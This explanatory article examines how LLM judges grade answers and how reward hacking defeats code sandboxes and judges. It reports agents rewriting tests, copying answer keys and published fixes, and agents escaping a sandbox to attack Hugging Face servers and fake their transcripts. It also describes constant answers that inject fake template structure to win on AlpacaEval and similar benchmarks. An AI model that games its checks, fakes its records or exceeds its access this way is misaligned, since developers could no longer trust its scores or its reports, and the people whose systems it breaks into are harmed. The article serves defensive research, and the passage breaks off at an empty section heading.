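# Isolating LLM judges from the text they grade: the counterpart of locking down a code sandbox

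## How a language model grades another model's answers

An LLM judge is a large language model that reads an answer to a question and returns a score, a verdict or a preference between two answers. The answer usually comes from another language model, which researchers call the policy. In reinforcement learning, the word means the system being trained, but here it covers any model that writes the answers, even one that is only being evaluated. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge". Judges now help decide which models rank highest on public leaderboards and which answers a model learns to give during training.

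### Why use a judge at all

Some tasks don't need a judge because a program can check the answer, either by running code against a set of tests or by comparing the last line of a maths solution with the known result. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes such checks as giving clear pass or fail signals, and notes that their main limit is that they work only where a correct answer or an exact specification is available.

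Much of what people ask a chatbot has neither. Zheng and colleagues built a set of 80 test questions that includes requests to write a travel blog post about Hawaii and to explain economic indicators to a five-year-old. They judged it extremely hard to write a rule-based program that could grade the replies. They also found that older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, were ineffective. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a good medical reply has to be correct, complete, relevant and safe, and that no single test captures all four.

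People can grade such answers, but they are slow and expensive. The original argument for using an LLM judge was that its judgments came close to theirs. In Zheng and colleagues' data, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. That figure comes from ordinary answers by 2023 chatbots, so it is weak evidence of how well a judge would grade answers from a model trained to score well with that particular judge.

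Developers often use both kinds of grading together. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, describes a single reinforcement learning stage in which fixed rules set the reward for reasoning and agent tasks, while a language model grades answers to general tasks against a separate list of criteria for each prompt.

### One question, from prompt to verdict

A medical question from the training data in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows the steps. A 50-year-old man weighing 65 kg has dangerously acidic blood, with a base deficit of 40 milliequivalents (mEq) per litre. How much sodium bicarbonate should he get in the first four hours? According to the reference answer, a full correction would take 780 mEq (40 × 65 × 0.3), but he should get only about 150 mEq in the first four hours because correcting too fast can harm him.

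The policy receives only the question. Suppose it replies that the formula gives 780 mEq, shows the multiplication, and advises about 150 mEq over the first four hours without explaining why the dose is so much lower.

A program now inserts this reply into the judge template, a fixed text with empty slots. One of Gunjal and colleagues' templates begins with instructions that describe the judge as an expert evaluator and direct it to rate a response from 1 to 10 by how well it satisfies a list of criteria. The template also specifies the output format, a small data record with a single field for the rating. Labeled slots for the question, the response and the criteria follow. The judge reads the filled template as one sequence of text, which contains both the developer's instructions and the policy's reply, and writes out its rating. Another program extracts the rating and rescales it to between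 0 and 1.

Mahmoud and colleagues use a more detailed template. Their judge returns a short explanation and a true or false for each numbered criterion. If a criterion has several parts, they tell the judge to answer "true" only when the response meets all of them, unless the parts are only examples.

### Comparison, reference answer, rubric

In the simplest setup, a developer gives the model a question and an answer and asks only for a score, such as a rating from 1 to 10. Developers do use this method, but they usually also give the model something to check the answer against.

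In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question with two replies and names the better one or declares a tie. The order of the replies can change the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues showed judges two similar replies and then swapped them, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in only 65% of cases and an early Claude model in 24%. The test was hard, since the replies were sometimes too close for a person to separate. Evaluators commonly run each comparison in both orders because of this sensitivity to order.

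A judge can also check an answer against a reference answer that the developer already trusts. This helps most when the judge cannot reliably work out the solution itself. On ten maths questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct in 14 of 20 trials with the standard template and in 3 of 20 with a reference solution. The gap is large, although the sample is small. In training, the judge usually uses the reference to give a graded score. For example, the baseline in *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) has a judge compare each reply with the reference text and give it 1 to 10 points.

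The third form replaces the single reference answer with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria by which the judge scores a reply. The judge may grade a criterion on a scale or answer it yes or no. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, call yes-or-no criteria "atomic" because the judge decides whether something holds, not how much. Experts can write rubrics by hand, but for a whole training set another language model normally writes them. Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o turn the reference answers to about 20,000 medical questions into rubrics averaging 7.5 criteria each.

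A judge that checks a reply against a reference answer or a rubric is often called a verifier. The term is a little strong, since the judge is still a language model reading a text. *Autorubric* (2026) states that rewards from a rubric are interpretable, but that no program can confirm them the way it can confirm that a test passed.

### The rubric reward

To turn a list of yes-or-no verdicts into one number, Gunjal and colleagues take the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

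$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so a question with twenty criteria counts no more than one with seven.

The rubric for the bicarbonate question has seven criteria. The first four, with weights 5, 5, 4 and 3, are enough to show the arithmetic. The table scores four possible replies. Reply A meets every criterion. Reply B, described above, gives the right dose and the working but no reason for the caution. Reply C gives only the right dose. Reply D applies the formula and then recommends the full 780 mEq within four hours.

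| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 5 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Explains why only a partial correction is safe | 4 | yes | no | no | no |
| Shows the steps to 780 before giving the lower dose | 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Weight met, out of 17 | | 17 | 13 | 5 | 5 |
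| Reward | | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Replies C and D get the same reward, although C would treat the patient correctly and D would give him about five times the recommended dose. The judge answered every question on the list correctly, and the rewards are equal because of how the questions are weighted. A fuller rubric might separate the two replies, but any finite list will have some version of this problem.

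In their training runs, Gunjal and colleagues varied the formula by replacing the individual weights with one fixed weight per category, from 1.0 for essential criteria down to 0.3 for optional ones. They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating, which worked better overall than the explicit sum. Mahmoud and colleagues' formula allows negative weights for undesirable features, such as wordiness, and credits an answer for each such feature it lacks, so even an answer with no content would get that credit.

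### What happens to the score

One use of the score is to rank models. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a platform best known for votes by human users, also had an automatic version. GPT-4-Turbo compared each model's answers to 350 prompts with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-3.5-Turbo, showing each pair in both orders, for 700 comparisons per model. A win earned 10 points, a tie 5 and a loss 0, with clear wins and losses counted three times, and the model's score was the average. Once running, such leaderboards need no human graders, so anyone can add a model in an afternoon.

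A score from a language model judge depends on the judge as well as on the model being graded. *MeditronFO* (2026), which presents a pipeline for building medical language models, used such a judge on HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. This judge was more lenient than the benchmark's original judge on criteria specific to a single conversation and stricter on general criteria. No constant correction could remove the difference, so the paper compares models only when the same judge graded them, and does not compare its results with published scores.

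The judge's other use is to provide the reward in reinforcement learning. The policy (the model being trained) answers many questions, the judge scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The judging can be cheap. In *Autorubric*, 50 training steps cost about $12 in judge fees.

The same judge often supplies the training reward and grades the trained policy. In *MatrixReward* (2026), Qwen3.6-35B-A3B does both, grading the policy on four benchmarks. Gunjal and colleagues report that rubric rewards beat bare 1-to-10 scores by up to a relative 31% on HealthBench, but GPT-4o-mini judged both the training and that evaluation. Any quirk of the judge that the policy picked up in training would raise both the reward and the evaluation score. Their gain of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but easier to trust, because that benchmark is a multiple-choice science test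 with known answers.

### Group-relative training

Most of the training experiments in this area use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the policy writes a group of answers, typically 8 or 16, though *DeepSeekMath* itself used 64. The judge or a program gives each answer a reward. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean reward from each one and divides by the group's standard deviation:

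$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The result, $A_i$, is the answer's advantage. Training makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Two further terms limit how much a single update can change the policy and how far the policy can drift from a fixed reference copy of itself.

If the four bicarbonate replies form a group, the mean reward is 0.59 and the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of answers, is 0.35. Reply A gets an advantage of +1.17, B gets +0.50, and C and D get −0.83 each. The policy learns to write more like A and, less strongly, more like B, and to avoid C and D equally.

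Only differences in reward within the group affect the advantages. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) notes that if all the answers get the same reward, the group contributes no advantage signal, whether the answers were all excellent or all useless. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a side effect of dividing by the standard deviation, which is that the advantages come out larger when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, because the spread is small. Some developers now leave the division out, and the formula in *DeepSeek-V3.2* only subtracts the mean.

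### When the judge is wrong

Reward hacking means raising the score without doing the task better, and the policy need not intend it. Training makes the policy more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the group's average. If an answer scored that high because of a fault in the judge, training reinforces whatever triggered the fault along with the answer's other features.

The basic measure of that kind of fault is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong or empty answers that a judge accepts. Some judges do accept empty answers. Mahmoud and colleagues use a different denominator. They report that GPT-4o-mini, checked against a panel of stronger models, wrongly credited 19.8% of criteria on science questions. That is a share of all its judgments, including those on criteria the answer met, so the figure would be higher as a share of unmet criteria alone.

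Even a low false-positive rate can matter under GRPO. Suppose all sixteen answers in a group for a hard question are wrong, and the judge rejects fifteen and accepts one, a false-positive rate of about 6% on this group. The mean reward is 0.06 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the accepted answer gets an advantage of +3.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. Training reinforces only the accepted wrong answer, and does so more strongly than it reinforced the perfect reply A in the group of four.

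A judge's errors do more harm when the policy can exploit them repeatedly. Random errors push the policy in different directions, so their effects should largely cancel over thousands of questions. But if the judge wrongly accepts answers that have a particular feature, the policy learns to include that feature more often, and its score rises while its answers get no better.

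## What locking down a code sandbox achieves, and its counterparts for a judge

When a program grades code by running tests, the policy is usually an agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files. It works in a sandbox, an isolated computer set up for the task. Confident wording doesn't affect test results, but the agent can sometimes reach the tests or a copy of the answer. Sandbox hardening closes the routes by which code written by the policy could read, change or bypass its grader. It has a good record, so it looks like a natural model for protecting LLM judges.

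### How agents cheat a code grader

The crudest method is to rewrite the tests. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models on programming problems with GRPO. They deliberately gave the models write access to the function that runs the tests, but never prompted them to use it. Both models tried to rewrite the tests from the first training step, but at first their own solutions could not pass the tests they wrote. They went back to solving the problems, earned little reward because the problems were hard, and after about 25 steps returned to rewriting the tests. This time they replaced the checks with lines that only printed a message, so any solution passed. Each model followed this sequence in all five repetitions. Wu and Tang point out that restricting an agent's permissions on the tests is simpler than the training method they propose. A developer can make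 the test files read-only, or keep the real tests outside the sandbox and run them only after the agent has finished.

Protecting the files does not help if the submitted code runs in the same process as the grader. KernelBench, a benchmark that asks for fast programs for graphics chips, timed each submission with a standard Python function. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* that a submission could replace this function with one that always returns zero. The grader would then report an infinite speedup for an unoptimized program. They suggest checking that the timer is intact, or moving the timing into a separate process that the agent cannot modify.

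Agents also look for the answer in the sandbox. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave agents a 50-megabyte log file and asked for the identifiers of certain entries. Doing this honestly takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 listed the directory, found a grader file that already contained the identifiers, and copied them out in two steps. When Thaman removed that file from the sandbox, o3 solved the task properly.

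This problem is harder for benchmarks built from real software. In the SWE-bench family, each task is a bug that the maintainers of a public project have already fixed. The agent gets the code as it stood before the fix, and hidden tests check its patch. But the fix is still on the public web, and often in the version history that comes with the code. Developers can block access to the version history and restrict the network.

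An agent that can see the tests can write a program that handles only those cases. Held-out tests, which the agent never sees, are meant to catch this. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) held out 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. It found far more cheating when the tests were faulty. OpenAI's Codex hardcoded answers 44% of the time on nine problems whose tests rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules, against 0.7% on the other 145.

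### How much hardening helps

In a 2026 audit at Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, a model read 731 attempts at the SWE-bench Pro benchmark by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max, without seeing which ones had passed. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that Opus had found the published fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word in 57% of the attempts, and had taken it from the version history in 9%. Among successful attempts, 63% had retrieved the fix.

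Jain then reran the benchmark with the version history removed until scoring and the network blocked except for an approved list of package registries. Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one percentage point.

The scores fell less than one would expect from the audit. If 63% of Opus's successes came from retrieval, retrieval accounted for about 55 of its 87 points, yet its score fell by only 14 when the routes were closed. Opus apparently could have written most of the fixes it looked up. Some of the 14-point drop may also reflect the loss of legitimate web use, since the strict setup blocks documentation as well as solutions. Jain adds that the gap depends on the prompt and that agents cheated more when told to keep working without stopping. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed later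 history from their own task images, but Cursor was using older copies.

Thaman's experiment covers more models and more kinds of cheating. Thirteen models from four companies worked through multi-step tasks such as building a data pipeline or speeding up a program. The baseline sandbox followed common practice, with the grading scripts in the agent's workspace and the grader's metadata next to the input files. The hardened version restricted file access, protected the evaluation files, checked each step, randomized intermediate outputs and gave no credit for malformed results. The share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Protecting the evaluation files and parsing strictly, without the other measures, cut exploits by 41.5%. Restricting file access alone cut them by 36.9%. The full set cut them by 87.7%, so the measures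 seem to overlap only partly in the exploits they stop.

The real rate in the hardened sandbox could be higher than 0.8%, because Thaman counted exploits by applying fixed rules to the agents' logs, and a new kind of exploit might not match any of them. Agents also cheat more on harder tasks. On more demanding versions of the same tasks, with the same shortcuts available, o3's exploit rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. Two Claude models that had not cheated on the standard versions cheated in 1.8% and 1.2% of runs on the harder ones. So a developer can't infer much about hard tasks from a low rate on easy ones.

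Most hardening is manual because someone has to discover each exploit and patch that one grader. In June 2026 Zhong and colleagues published a way to automate it. They first measured how often graders could be cheated by telling three frontier models to cheat on 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks, without showing them the graders' code. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. One of those tasks asked the agent to configure a virtual display with three resolutions. Agents passed by installing empty packages with the right names, by running a dummy process that looked like the display server, or by replacing the program that reports the resolutions.

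The method uses three agents in a loop. A hacker tries to pass the tests without doing the task, a fixer patches the tests to reject whatever the hacker found, and a solver then attempts the task honestly. If the solver fails, the system discards the patch, because otherwise the fixer could block every exploit by rejecting all submissions.

A relatively weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, played both hacker and fixer. To test the results, Zhong and colleagues told the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro to carry out exploits from a list of publicly reported ones. Its success rate fell from 62% to 0% on KernelBench, but only from 50% to 39% on Terminal Bench, a set of varied command-line tasks. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had to find its own exploits, its success rate on Terminal Bench fell from 39% to 17%. KernelBench probably improved more because all its tasks in the study share one grader, so a single good fix protects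 them all, whereas each Terminal Bench task needs its own tests.

Hardening can also rule out legitimate solutions. To save time on KernelBench, the researchers replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution. The fixer then blocked a legitimate way of loading compiled code, and the check still passed because the reference solution didn't use that feature.

### When the sandbox itself fails

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a given software vulnerability and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's technical report, each agent ran in its own container without direct internet access. But the agents needed to install software packages, so OpenAI hosted an internal package server, Artifactory, which could fetch them from outside.

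Agents used that server to leave notes for one another, and exploited flaws in it to send their own requests to the internet. OpenAI took the compromised server offline on July 5, patched the known flaws and resumed cybersecurity testing on July 7. A day later, agents had found a new way through. They then ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts.

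The research organization METR investigated with help from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents worked out how to compute the flag for any task within hours of setting up the board. They kept going because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a language model would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's account places more emphasis on the search for solutions, but also describes the agents' worry about the scorer.

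The agents also developed ways to fake the record of their own actions, and METR found small-scale faking in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The faking was meant to fool a judge checking the transcripts, but OpenAI's version of the benchmark never included this check.

Several conditions made the incident more likely. The benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. OpenAI had also turned off safeguards that it uses in its products. In a later test, it found that ChatGPT's normal setup and system prompt could cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But the weakness in the sandbox was an ordinary one, a connection left open because the agents needed it for legitimate work. Jain's stricter setup keeps a similar opening for package registries, and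 Jain describes it as a best-effort control. After the incident, OpenAI removed Artifactory from these sandboxes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

### Four routes to a judge's verdict

A policy can raise an LLM judge's verdict by accessing the judge's files or process, by learning the criteria, by writing text that the judge treats as instructions or as part of its template, or by writing content that persuades the judge as it evaluates the text. All four methods have an equivalent in code, but hardening blocks only three of them.

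| Route | Equivalent in code | Sandbox measure | Counterpart for a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's files and process | Editing or deleting tests | Protected files, grader outside the sandbox | Run the judge where the policy has no access |
| Knowledge of the criteria | Reading tests, cached answers, history or the published fix | Held-out tests, sealed history, network limits | Hide the rubric and any reference answer |
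| Text taken as instructions or template | Submitted code that alters the grader while running | Separate process, strict parsing | Separate the answer from the instructions, or clean it first |
| Content the judge weighs | The submitted program's behavior on the tests | None | None |

The judge's files and process are the easiest to protect. Many policies only produce text, so they have no access to them. Protection matters for agents with tools, and it has to cover everything that determines the score, including the template, the saved results and the program that extracts the rating from the judge's output.

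Hiding the criteria makes an attack harder to find. On one KernelBench task, the reported speedup was the reference program's running time divided by the submission's. An agent could raise its score by slowing down the reference, and one that did so got a reported speedup of 93,862 times. Zhong and colleagues found that agents that could read the grader's code succeeded with this trick twice, while none of the 49 attempts without access did. An agent could still have guessed the formula without seeing the code, and a policy in training can learn a good deal about a hidden rubric from its rewards.

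The comparison with a code sandbox is weakest for prompt injection, where the judge takes text in the answer as instructions. When a grader runs submitted code in a separate process, the operating system enforces the boundary between them. A judge reads its template and the answer as one sequence of text, and language models do not reliably separate instructions from the text they are meant to process. Developers can mark where the answer begins and ends, but this only works if the judge treats everything between the marks as material to grade.

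A judge can't be isolated from the content of an answer, because its job is to respond to that content. If nothing in an answer could change the verdict, no policy could cheat the judge, but every answer would get the same score, and under GRPO the policy would learn nothing. Unless the judge's judgment is perfect, some content will persuade it to give a higher score than the answer deserves, even without hidden instructions or access to the judge. OpenAI lists "persuading LLM-based reward models" as a form of reward hacking, alongside manipulating the grading infrastructure.

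### Weak tests are the coding version of a persuadable judge

A perfect sandbox does not help when the tests accept a wrong program, because the agent can pass by submitting its code in the normal way, without touching anything it shouldn't. In the *EvilGenie* experiments, Anthropic's Claude Code wrote a program that solved small inputs exactly and printed 0 for all large ones, guessing that most of the large test cases had that answer. Gabor and colleagues class such programs as heuristic solutions, a gray area short of outright reward hacking. In three cases, one of Claude Code's heuristics also passed the held-out tests, because the benchmark's test cases covered the problem poorly and the hidden ones had the same gaps as the visible ones.

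On SWE-bench, wrong patches pass fairly often. *UTBoost* (2025) generated additional tests and found 26 tasks in the Verified subset whose original tests were insufficient. On those tasks, 92 of the 584 patches that had passed were wrong. *SWE-Proof* (2026) audited more aggressively by having a model write tests to distinguish each passing patch from the maintainers' fix. It overturned 26.8% of the patches that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified.

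Another approach, in *SWE-ABS* (2026), is to generate plausible wrong patches that pass the existing tests and then add tests that reject them. The resulting suite rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20%. Some of the rejected patches may be correct, because a correct patch can differ from the maintainers' fix. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of this work, notes that the *SWE-ABS* team first had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of 500 tasks because those tests depended on particular behavior of the reference patch.

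So a coding benchmark can have both an exposed grader and a grader that misjudges programs. The second problem is easier to reduce for code than for an essay or a medical reply. Once someone adds a good test, it catches the same fault every time. Sometimes developers can also state exactly what the program must do in a formal language, whereas nobody has a formal specification of a good explanation or sound advice. In *SWE-Proof*, the audit lowered the average pass rate by only 0.1 points when agents wrote their own formal specifications, compared with 27.0 points when the specifications were in structured but ordinary language.

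### One system that failed both ways

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that had both a sandbox failure and a judge failure. The system improves agents that review contracts, check legal compliance and assess code. One language model repeatedly rewrites an agent's prompt, and the system keeps a new version if its score does not fall. The system doesn't train any model weights, but it creates much the same pressure as reinforcement learning because the grader's scores determine which changes survive. The paper is a field report on an internal system, with single runs and test suites of 9 to 100 cases, so its numbers are rough.

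In early sandbox runs, the agents had tools for reading files, and their workspace still contained results from previous evaluations. They opened the saved results, found the expected answer for the current case and returned it verbatim. On a contract-analysis suite, the same agent scored 47 out of 47 before Wahi deleted the saved files and removed the tools, and 68.1% afterward. On five other suites, scores fell from 100% to between 35.3% and 88.9%. Some of the decline may have come from losing the tools, since agents in one baseline kept trying to open files they could no longer reach until they ran out of time.

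A faulty reference answer in the contract suite exposed the cheating by accident. It told the agent to flag a single period as a fatal violation. No honest reading of the contract would produce that answer, so a perfect score proved that the agent had seen the answer key. Wahi now plants such impossible cases deliberately and calls them canaries. They can reveal a leak even when nobody knows how it happened, unless the agent cheats selectively and fails the canary on purpose.

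In another early failure, Wahi was using a similar loop to improve a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, and the optimizer could rewrite the judge's instructions. One edit replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without ratings, and the parser filled in a 3 for everything. Since 3 was closer to the reference scores than the judge's earlier 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system promoted the empty rubric. A parser that rejected missing ratings would have prevented this.

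The judge failure needed no access to anything. In the compliance suites, an LLM judge compared the agent's explanation of a problem with one written by a human reviewer. The optimizer found that this judge weighted certain keywords heavily, and it changed the prompt so that the agent wrapped every explanation in boilerplate full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not change.

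A sealed sandbox would not have prevented this, because the boilerplate was an ordinary part of the answer. Held-out cases graded by the same judge would probably not have exposed it either, since the same keywords would have raised those scores too. Checking whether the agent found more real defects exposed the problem, because that measure did not depend on the judge's opinion of the explanation.

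In Wahi's current design, called PROCTOR, language models cannot overrule mechanical checks. A program can reject a proposed prompt for adding too many examples or for telling the agent to read files. A language model called the Teacher then reviews the prompt for things that a program cannot check, such as whether a new rule would apply beyond the cases that led to it. The Teacher is a judge too, and it makes mistakes. The system logged 13 rejections and reversals, and six of them were changes that the Teacher had approved but that lowered the pass rate in testing. One lowered a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

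Wahi also tried to improve the code-quality judge directly. Four rounds of clearer definitions, caps on scores for known defects and added checking steps left its exact agreement with the reference scores no higher than the initial 46.3%. Asking for reasons before the score instead of after raised agreement from 42.6% in the previous round to 51.9%. Wahi treats this as evidence that structural constraints work better than advice to the judge. But the net gain from the start was three of 54 code repositories, and a model had produced the reference scores for 39 of the 54.

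## Constant answers that win on AlpacaEval 2.0 and similar benchmarks

In October 2024, researchers led from Sea AI Lab in Singapore showed that a program that never reads the question could top a public chatbot leaderboard. The program, which they called a null model, is a few lines of code that return the same text every time. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested null models on three popular benchmarks, all with a GPT-4 judge from November 2023. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the best null model scored 86.5%, against 57.5% for the best verified chatbot. The null model had no access to the judge's files or process and won entirely through the text it gave the judge to read.

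### How AlpacaEval 2.0 scores a model

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions, which its developers chose to resemble what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early Stanford chatbot. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the reference answer to each instruction and is also the judge. It reads the instruction, the tested model's answer and the reference answer, then replies with the label of the better answer. The benchmark records the probability the judge gives to the tested model's label. The win rate is the average of these probabilities over all 805 instructions, so a model exactly as good as the reference scores 50%.

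The software randomizes the order of the two answers so that position bias, the judge's tendency to favor one position, doesn't consistently help one side. The bias can still affect individual comparisons.

Judges also tend to prefer long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured this by asking the same model to be brief or detailed. GPT-4 Turbo scored 22.9% against its own standard answers when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. To correct for length, they fitted a regression that predicts the judge's preference from three things:

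$$P(\text{win}) = \text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{\text{std}(\ell_m - \ell_b)}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

The subscripts $m$ and $b$ stand for the tested model and the baseline, $\ell$ is the length of an answer, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$. The tanh function flattens the effect of very large length differences. The length-controlled win rate, which the leaderboard uses by default, sets the length term to zero to estimate how often the model would have won if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. With it, the scores for the concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 Turbo moved to 41.9% and 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

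Dubois and colleagues considered deliberate cheating. Someone could cut every weak answer to a few characters and leave the strong ones intact, so that the regression would attribute the losses to length. When they did this to a set of GPT-4 answers with a raw win rate of 3.7%, the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. A penalty on large values of $\phi$ reduced it to 12.2%. This penalty relies on the judge comparing the right two answers.

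### What the cheater could see

Zheng, Pang and colleagues assumed a cheater who could query the judge through a commercial interface but could not inspect its parameters. They also assumed the cheater had not seen the benchmark's instructions, although anyone can download them. This made the task harder, because the same fixed text had to win on unfamiliar instructions. The cheater did know the official judge template, which AlpacaEval publishes.

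They first tried constant texts containing self-praise or a request to win, with almost no success. A string of characters optimized by a program to sway the judge, with no other structure, was also ineffective against GPT-4. They succeeded with a text they wrote by hand to look like part of the template.

### How the constant answer works

The AlpacaEval template puts each answer in a labeled field of a data record. The constant answer opens with characters that look like the end of its own field, then gives a made-up instruction and pair of answers in the template's format. Because nothing else marks the end of the submitted answer, the judge often mistakes the fake comparison for the real one.

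When the null model's answer is in second place, the two fake answers are identical, so the judge can't choose between them on quality. GPT-4 Turbo's position bias then leads it to pick the first, which carries the null model's label. When the null model's answer is in first place, the real reference answer comes after it and becomes part of the fake comparison. The reference answer then looks like a reply that ignored the made-up instruction, and the judge again picks the null model.

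The same text therefore wins in either position, though by a different mechanism in each. Judging every pair in both orders, the usual remedy for position bias, would not have helped.

The other two benchmarks have different templates, so each needed its own constant answer. Arena-Hard-Auto compares a model's answers to 500 prompts with those of an older GPT-4. Under its template, the judge writes its own answer, looks for mistakes in both replies, and then gives a verdict on a five-step scale. The constant answer included instructions to skip the steps before the verdict. On MT-Bench's 80 questions, the judge rates a single answer from 1 to 10. With no second answer, there was no position bias to exploit, so the null model had to rely on the fake structure alone.

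### The scores

The table compares the null models with the best entries on each leaderboard before October 2024. Outside developers submitted the "Community" entries, and the maintainers did not verify them.

| Entry | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw (%) | Arena-Hard-Auto (%) | MT-Bench (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best verified model | 57.5 | 51.3 | 82.6 | 8.96 |
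| Best community entry | 78.5 | 77.6 | – | – |
| Null model, handmade text | 76.8 | 59.5 | 67.2 | 7.75 |
| Null model, after automated search | 86.5 | 76.9 | 83.0 | 9.55 |

The handmade text alone beat every verified model on AlpacaEval. An automated search then improved it by adding a prefix tuned on ten instructions from an unrelated public dataset. Those ten were enough for the text to work on 805 unseen instructions, which suggests that it acts on the judge's template and depends little on the instruction it is paired with.

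The null model did not clearly win on every measure. Its score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto ties with the best real model's, since both scores have a margin of error of up to two points. On AlpacaEval's raw win rate, it finished just behind the best community entry.

The length correction raised the handmade text's score by 17 points and the optimized one's by almost 10, because the constant answers were short and the regression attributed some of their losses to their length. Dubois and colleagues had found the same weakness with truncated answers. Even without the correction, the handmade text would have beaten the best verified model, 59.5% to 51.3%.

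A benchmark can follow human preferences closely and still be easy to cheat. LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, reported agreement with its human rankings of 89.1% for Arena-Hard-Auto, 81.2% for length-controlled AlpacaEval and 26.1% for MT-Bench, allowing for statistical uncertainty. Null models, which give the same answer to every prompt, matched or beat the best verified model on all three benchmarks.

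### Other judges

Zheng, Pang and colleagues repeated the AlpacaEval test with two open models as judges, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B. The handmade text had length-controlled win rates of only 2.9% and 0.4%. After a much longer automated search, the rates were 95.4% and 95.1%. When the search could use the real test instructions, both rates rose above 99%, so keeping the instructions secret had lowered them by less than five percentage points.

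They suggest that the handmade text did better on GPT-4 because GPT-4 follows instructions better, including fake ones. If so, judges could become easier to fool in this way as they improve. But the evidence is weak because it comes from three models, and position bias may explain part of the difference. When the handmade text is in second place, it relies on the judge preferring the first answer. Llama-3-70B strongly prefers the last answer, and the text had some effect on it only when the text came first. In any case, the search eliminated the difference, so a low score for a handmade attack is poor evidence that a judge is safe.

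High agreement with human preferences did not make a judge resistant to constant answers either. Llama-3-70B matched the majority human preference 68.8% of the time, about the same as GPT-4 (69.2%) and slightly more often than individual human annotators (65.7%), but it still gave a fixed, useless text a win rate of about 95%.

A cheater could add the optimized text to real answers instead of submitting a null model, which anyone who opened the file would notice. Zheng, Pang and colleagues tested this with answers from GPT-3.5. Without the added text, the answers scored 48.1% with the smaller Llama judge and 30.5% with the larger. With it, they scored above 90% with both. The researchers used null models mainly because these are the harder case, with no real content to help them win.

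### Two defenses that failed

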